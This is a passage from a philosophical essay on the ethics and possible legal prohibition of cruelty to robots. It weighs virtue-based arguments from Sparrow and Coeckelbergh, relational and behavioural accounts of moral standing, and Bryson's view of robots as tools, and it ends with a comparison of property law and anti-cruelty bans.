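4. So it is right to criticise what he does, whether or not it hurts anyone.

To support this argument, Sparrow imagines a man with two robot butlers, one black and one white. The man is always polite to the white one, but swears at the black one and sometimes beats it viciously. Many people would call this racist and wrong, although neither machine can feel insulted. The argument does not require the man to treat people any worse afterwards.

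The example is persuasive, but perhaps only because the black robot stands for black people. The man's treatment of it expresses contempt for them, as burning a flag can express contempt for a nation. It is less clear what a man expresses by beating a robot that represents no particular group.

Sparrow also compares cruelty to robots with attempted murder. A bungled murder attempt is nearly as bad as a murder, even if it never had a chance of succeeding. Cruelty to a robot, he thinks, is likewise still cruelty even though it cannot cause pain. But an attempted murderer is trying to kill somebody, whereas the man at home knows that his robot cannot feel and so is not trying to cause it pain. The comparison better fits the man described earlier who kicks his vacuum cleaner, wrongly believing that it can feel.

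Sparrow can still rely on his claim about enjoyment, but he applies it very broadly, concluding that "enjoying representations of unethical behaviour is unethical". This seems to condemn anyone who has enjoyed a murder mystery, though most readers enjoy the puzzle rather than the murder. Sweeney gives a similar example of children who make the skateboarder in a video game crash into walls because they find it funny. She thinks this could be a harmless love of slapstick.

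A narrower version of Sparrow's argument is more plausible. In this version, the man deserves criticism only if he enjoys the apparent suffering. One test is whether he would have as much fun with the robot's voice switched off. If he would, he is using the robot as a punchbag, but if he wouldn't, he seems to like the sound of somebody in pain. Many viewers of robot abuse thought badly of the attackers for much the same reason. An engineer who kicks a robot to test its balance has no such motive, so the criticism does not apply to him.

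Even the narrower version shows at most that the man has a cruel streak and indulged it, not that he wronged anyone, so the wrong is indirect.

#### Why kindness might not count

Sparrow argues that cruelty to a robot can show a vice even though kindness to one does not show a virtue. He finds nothing to admire in someone who pats a robot dog every day, takes it for walks and gives it treats. In his view, virtue, unlike vice, requires practical wisdom, which includes understanding how the world works, and a wise person knows that a robot dog gets nothing out of being patted.

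However, Sparrow thinks a person who winces when somebody kicks a robot dog may be showing genuine kindness, if the wince comes from concern for real dogs. So people who feel sorry for a robot in a video need not be foolish, even if it would be foolish to try to make the robot happy.

In *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, Coeckelbergh (2021) replies that vice also requires knowledge, because people can't deliberately do wrong without understanding what they are doing. If patting a robot is not real kindness because the robot feels nothing, it is hard to see why beating it should be real cruelty. He adds that someone could practise kindness on a robot in order to be kind to people later. Sparrow might accept this, because he allows that the argument would change if people's treatment of robots carried over to their treatment of other people.

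Coeckelbergh's objection about knowledge seriously challenges Sparrow's view. The best reply is that people can show a vice by what they enjoy, but must do some good to show kindness. A man who laughs at funerals shows something bad about himself even if he hurts no one, but a man who waters plastic flowers does not show that he is a good gardener.

Ordinary people may not judge as Sparrow does. *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment that tested whether observers condemn vice towards robots more readily than they praise virtue, and the results did not confirm that they do. Sparrow could answer that people ought to judge this way even if they don't.

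#### Robots as pseudo-persons

Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019), in *Sympathy for Dolores*, also start from virtue but reach a stronger conclusion, that social robots deserve moral consideration, though not rights. They think people recognise a social robot as a "pseudo-person" before they have time to reflect, and form something close to a social relationship with it. How a person behaves in that relationship can create lasting feelings and habits that corrupt his character.

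Unlike Sparrow's argument, the one made by Cappuccio and colleagues depends on how abusing robots affects the abuser's character, so it faces some of the same doubts as Kant's. If the man at home has beaten robots for years and is as kind as ever, they lose their main reason to object. It is also unclear why an effect on the abuser would mean that the robot deserves consideration, since a recovering alcoholic has good reason to avoid whisky without owing the whisky anything.

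The philosopher Shannon Vallor, whom Darling quotes in BBC Science Focus, makes a milder criticism. She argues that people who spend most of their free time torturing robots are not living well, because they are not developing any of the qualities that make a good human life. This seems true, but it is also true of people who spend most of their free time watching bad television. It is a reason to spend free time differently, and does not by itself show that beating a robot is wrong.

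### Whether relationships or behaviour can give a robot standing

The arguments so far justify protecting robots for the sake of people. Some philosophers think this is the wrong reason. David Gunkel objects that Darling wants to protect robots only "for our sake", which treats them as instruments. Flattery replies that if a robot feels nothing and has no moral standing, there is nobody to treat as an instrument. Gunkel's objection therefore works only if a robot can have moral standing without feeling anything.

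Gunkel and Coeckelbergh argue that it can. In Flattery's account, they begin with problems for the usual view that standing depends on what a being is like in itself:

1. People disagree about which properties matter, and about what words like "consciousness" mean.
2. Nobody can be certain which beings have these properties.
3. So standing should depend instead on how beings relate and respond to one another.

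On this view, a robot that lives with a family and answers to its name might have some moral standing, whether or not it feels anything. Few other views could justify saying that somebody wronged a robot that feels nothing.

The conclusion does not follow from the first two steps. A doctor who cannot tell whether a patient is conscious during an operation gives more anaesthetic to be safe. She does not decide that consciousness is unimportant. Uncertainty about whether a thing has feelings is likewise a reason to be careful with it, not a reason to stop caring whether it does.

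Relationships also seem to be the wrong basis for moral standing. An orphan whom nobody loves matters as much as a child with a large family, and slave owners did not make slavery acceptable by treating people as property. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh could reply that those relationships were bad, but the obvious reason they were bad is that enslaved people suffered and had lives of their own to lead. Those are facts about the enslaved people, not about how others responded to them.

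The relational view has a strange implication for the man at home. His robot may have standing for him to violate if he treated it as a friend for a year before beating it, but may have none if he has only ever treated it as a machine. Gunkel criticises Darling's proposal for putting humans at the centre, but Henrik Skaug Sætra, in an article in the collection *Should Robots Have Standing?*, calls the relational approach "neo-anthropocentric".

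John Danaher instead argues, according to Sweeney, that a robot can have significant moral status if it behaves equivalently to a being that has such status. The reasoning is that we can't directly observe what other people or animals feel either, so we judge by how they act, and it would be inconsistent to demand more of a robot.

One objection is that behaviour is better evidence in some cases than in others. A dog's yelp is good evidence of pain because pain is the best explanation for it. When Momo reported memory corruption after the assistant hit it with a book, the best explanation was that somebody had programmed it to say so. Danaher could reply that he means robots that match people or animals in everything they do, not ones that repeat a few prepared lines. The programmer's intentions would explain much less of such a robot's behaviour, so the objection would be weaker.

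Danaher's view therefore offers little support to people who object to abusing today's robots. A G1 can regain its balance after a kick, but in most other ways it does not behave like a person or a dog. Flattery also thinks that Danaher accepts the usual view of what moral standing is, and uses behaviour only to decide when to attribute it. If so, Danaher is not defending the idea that people can wrong a thing that feels nothing. If a robot did behave just like a person, his view would be a reason not to sell it, as well as a reason not to kick it.

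### Robots as tools

Joanna Bryson thinks this concern for robots is a mistake. In a 2010 article that Flattery discusses, she argues that people should treat robots as slaves, by which she means property with no rights. She says that using existing robots this way wrongs nobody because they are not conscious, and that treating them as similar to humans dehumanises people and diverts care and money from those who need them. She accepts that someone might build a robot that can suffer, but thinks designers should avoid creating anything to which its owner could have obligations.

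Bryson's worry about resources is a reason to refuse robots wages, but not to allow cruelty to them. Someone can agree with her that robots are tools and still think badly of the man at home, just as they can think badly of a person who enjoys stabbing photographs.

Flattery reaches a conclusion close to Bryson's through a different argument. If cruelty to lifelike robots is dangerous because it hardens people, he argues, it would be simpler not to make robots that seem able to suffer than to protect them by law. He proposes that designers minimise the appearance of sentience unless they have a good reason not to. Showing a robot's circuits through a clear panel would not be enough, because people may still react to its cries.

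There will sometimes be a good reason to make a robot seem alive. Sweeney describes PARO, a robot seal that keeps people with dementia company and reacts to them much as a pet would. A PARO that seemed less alive would probably comfort them less. But a robot can respond happily to stroking without screaming when somebody hits it, so designers could often keep the features that help people and leave out the ones that attract bullies. The drawback is that in several experiments, a robot's cries or pleas also made people stop.

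Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio accept that people can become attached to both robots and animals, but argue that attachment is not enough to make animals a model for how to treat robots, because animals suffer and robots do not. Flattery replies that Kant's argument for sparing animals was never based on their suffering.

Flattery is right about the form of the argument, but Johnson and Verdicchio's point still matters because most people's confidence that it is wrong to torture a dog comes from the dog's pain. Without the pain, only Kant's claim about hardening remains, and few people would find that convincing on its own. Someone who accepts laws against animal cruelty therefore need not accept similar laws for robots.

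Sweeney adds that a social robot is two things, a machine and a fictional character people imagine for it. The machine has no feelings and the character does not exist, so we can't hurt either. This resembles Clark and Fischer's account of robots as depictions, but Sweeney uses it to decide what people owe to robots. If she is right, nobody can directly wrong an existing robot, and the objection to beating one has to be about people.

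### What a ban on cruelty would add to property law

A law against cruelty to robots would be new mainly because it could apply to a robot's owner. The table compares existing property law with two possible bans.

| Act | Property law | Ban on public abuse only | Ban on all cruelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger smashes somebody's robot in the street | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| An owner beats his own robot in a park for fun | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
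| An owner beats his own robot at home for fun | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| An engineer kicks a robot in a laboratory to test its balance | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |

Darling's comparison with animal abuse laws points towards the last column, since those laws protect a dog from its owner. Besides Kant's argument, she gives another reason in a passage quoted in Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013), where she supposes that society wants to protect animals because people are attached to them, whatever the animals' own capacities. If so, attachment to robots could justify protecting them too. But attachment explains animal protection poorly. Flattery notes that these laws usually rest on the view that animals can feel, and people are often very attached to cars that their owners may legally crush.

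According to Flattery, Kamil Mamak is concerned about public violence against robots and the discomfort it causes, and writes that "private violence should not be banned." *Should Robots Have Standing?* summarises another article in which Mamak warns that people's concern for robots may conflict with laws that give priority to humans and sometimes require people to protect other people. A passer-by who rescues a humanoid from a fire and leaves a person behind could be breaking such a law. Any ban on robot abuse would need to make clear that humans take priority.

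The main objection to a ban of either kind is that it would punish harmless acts. Sweeney quotes John Stuart Mill's principle that the law may restrict people only to prevent harm to others. She argues that discomfort is not enough, since a liberal society does not ban tattoos, which some people find repulsive, and it lets television show boxers really hurting each other, sometimes with children watching. She thinks the distress of seeing somebody damage a robot is more like the short-lived distress of watching a sad film.

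Sweeney does accept limits on what people do in public. Swearing is usually legal, for example, but someone who swears loudly and repeatedly near children may be charged with disturbing the peace. The police could probably use similar laws against a man who batters a screaming humanoid outside a school. A specific ban on abusing robots in public might therefore add little beyond a clearer message that people disapprove.

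A ban on private cruelty needs a different justification, because nobody else sees the act. Bartneck and Keijsers argue against tolerating robot bullying on the grounds that few people think everything is acceptable as long as nobody gets hurt. They are probably right about what people think, but people can consider an act immoral without wanting to make it a crime. The character argument does not support a criminal law either, since states do not usually prosecute people for enjoying the wrong things. The only justification left among these arguments is the Kantian claim that cruelty to robots leads to cruelty to people, and the evidence for it is too weak to justify policing what people do at home.

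Even good evidence for that claim might not justify a law. Flattery considers the objection that a law against everything that makes people more likely to mistreat others would also ban having a third drink or working as a police officer. He replies that lawmakers need not ban every such activity, and that a law could cover only very lifelike robots. But lawmakers would then have to show that robot abuse is more dangerous than the many other activities they allow, and that the law's benefit outweighs the burden on useful robots. Sweeney fears that robot rights would burden the makers of machines like PARO.

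Such a law would also be hard to write. A court can ask whether a dog suffered unnecessarily, but it could ask only whether a robot seemed to suffer. Whether the man at home was committing a crime might then depend on whether his robot's speaker was on.
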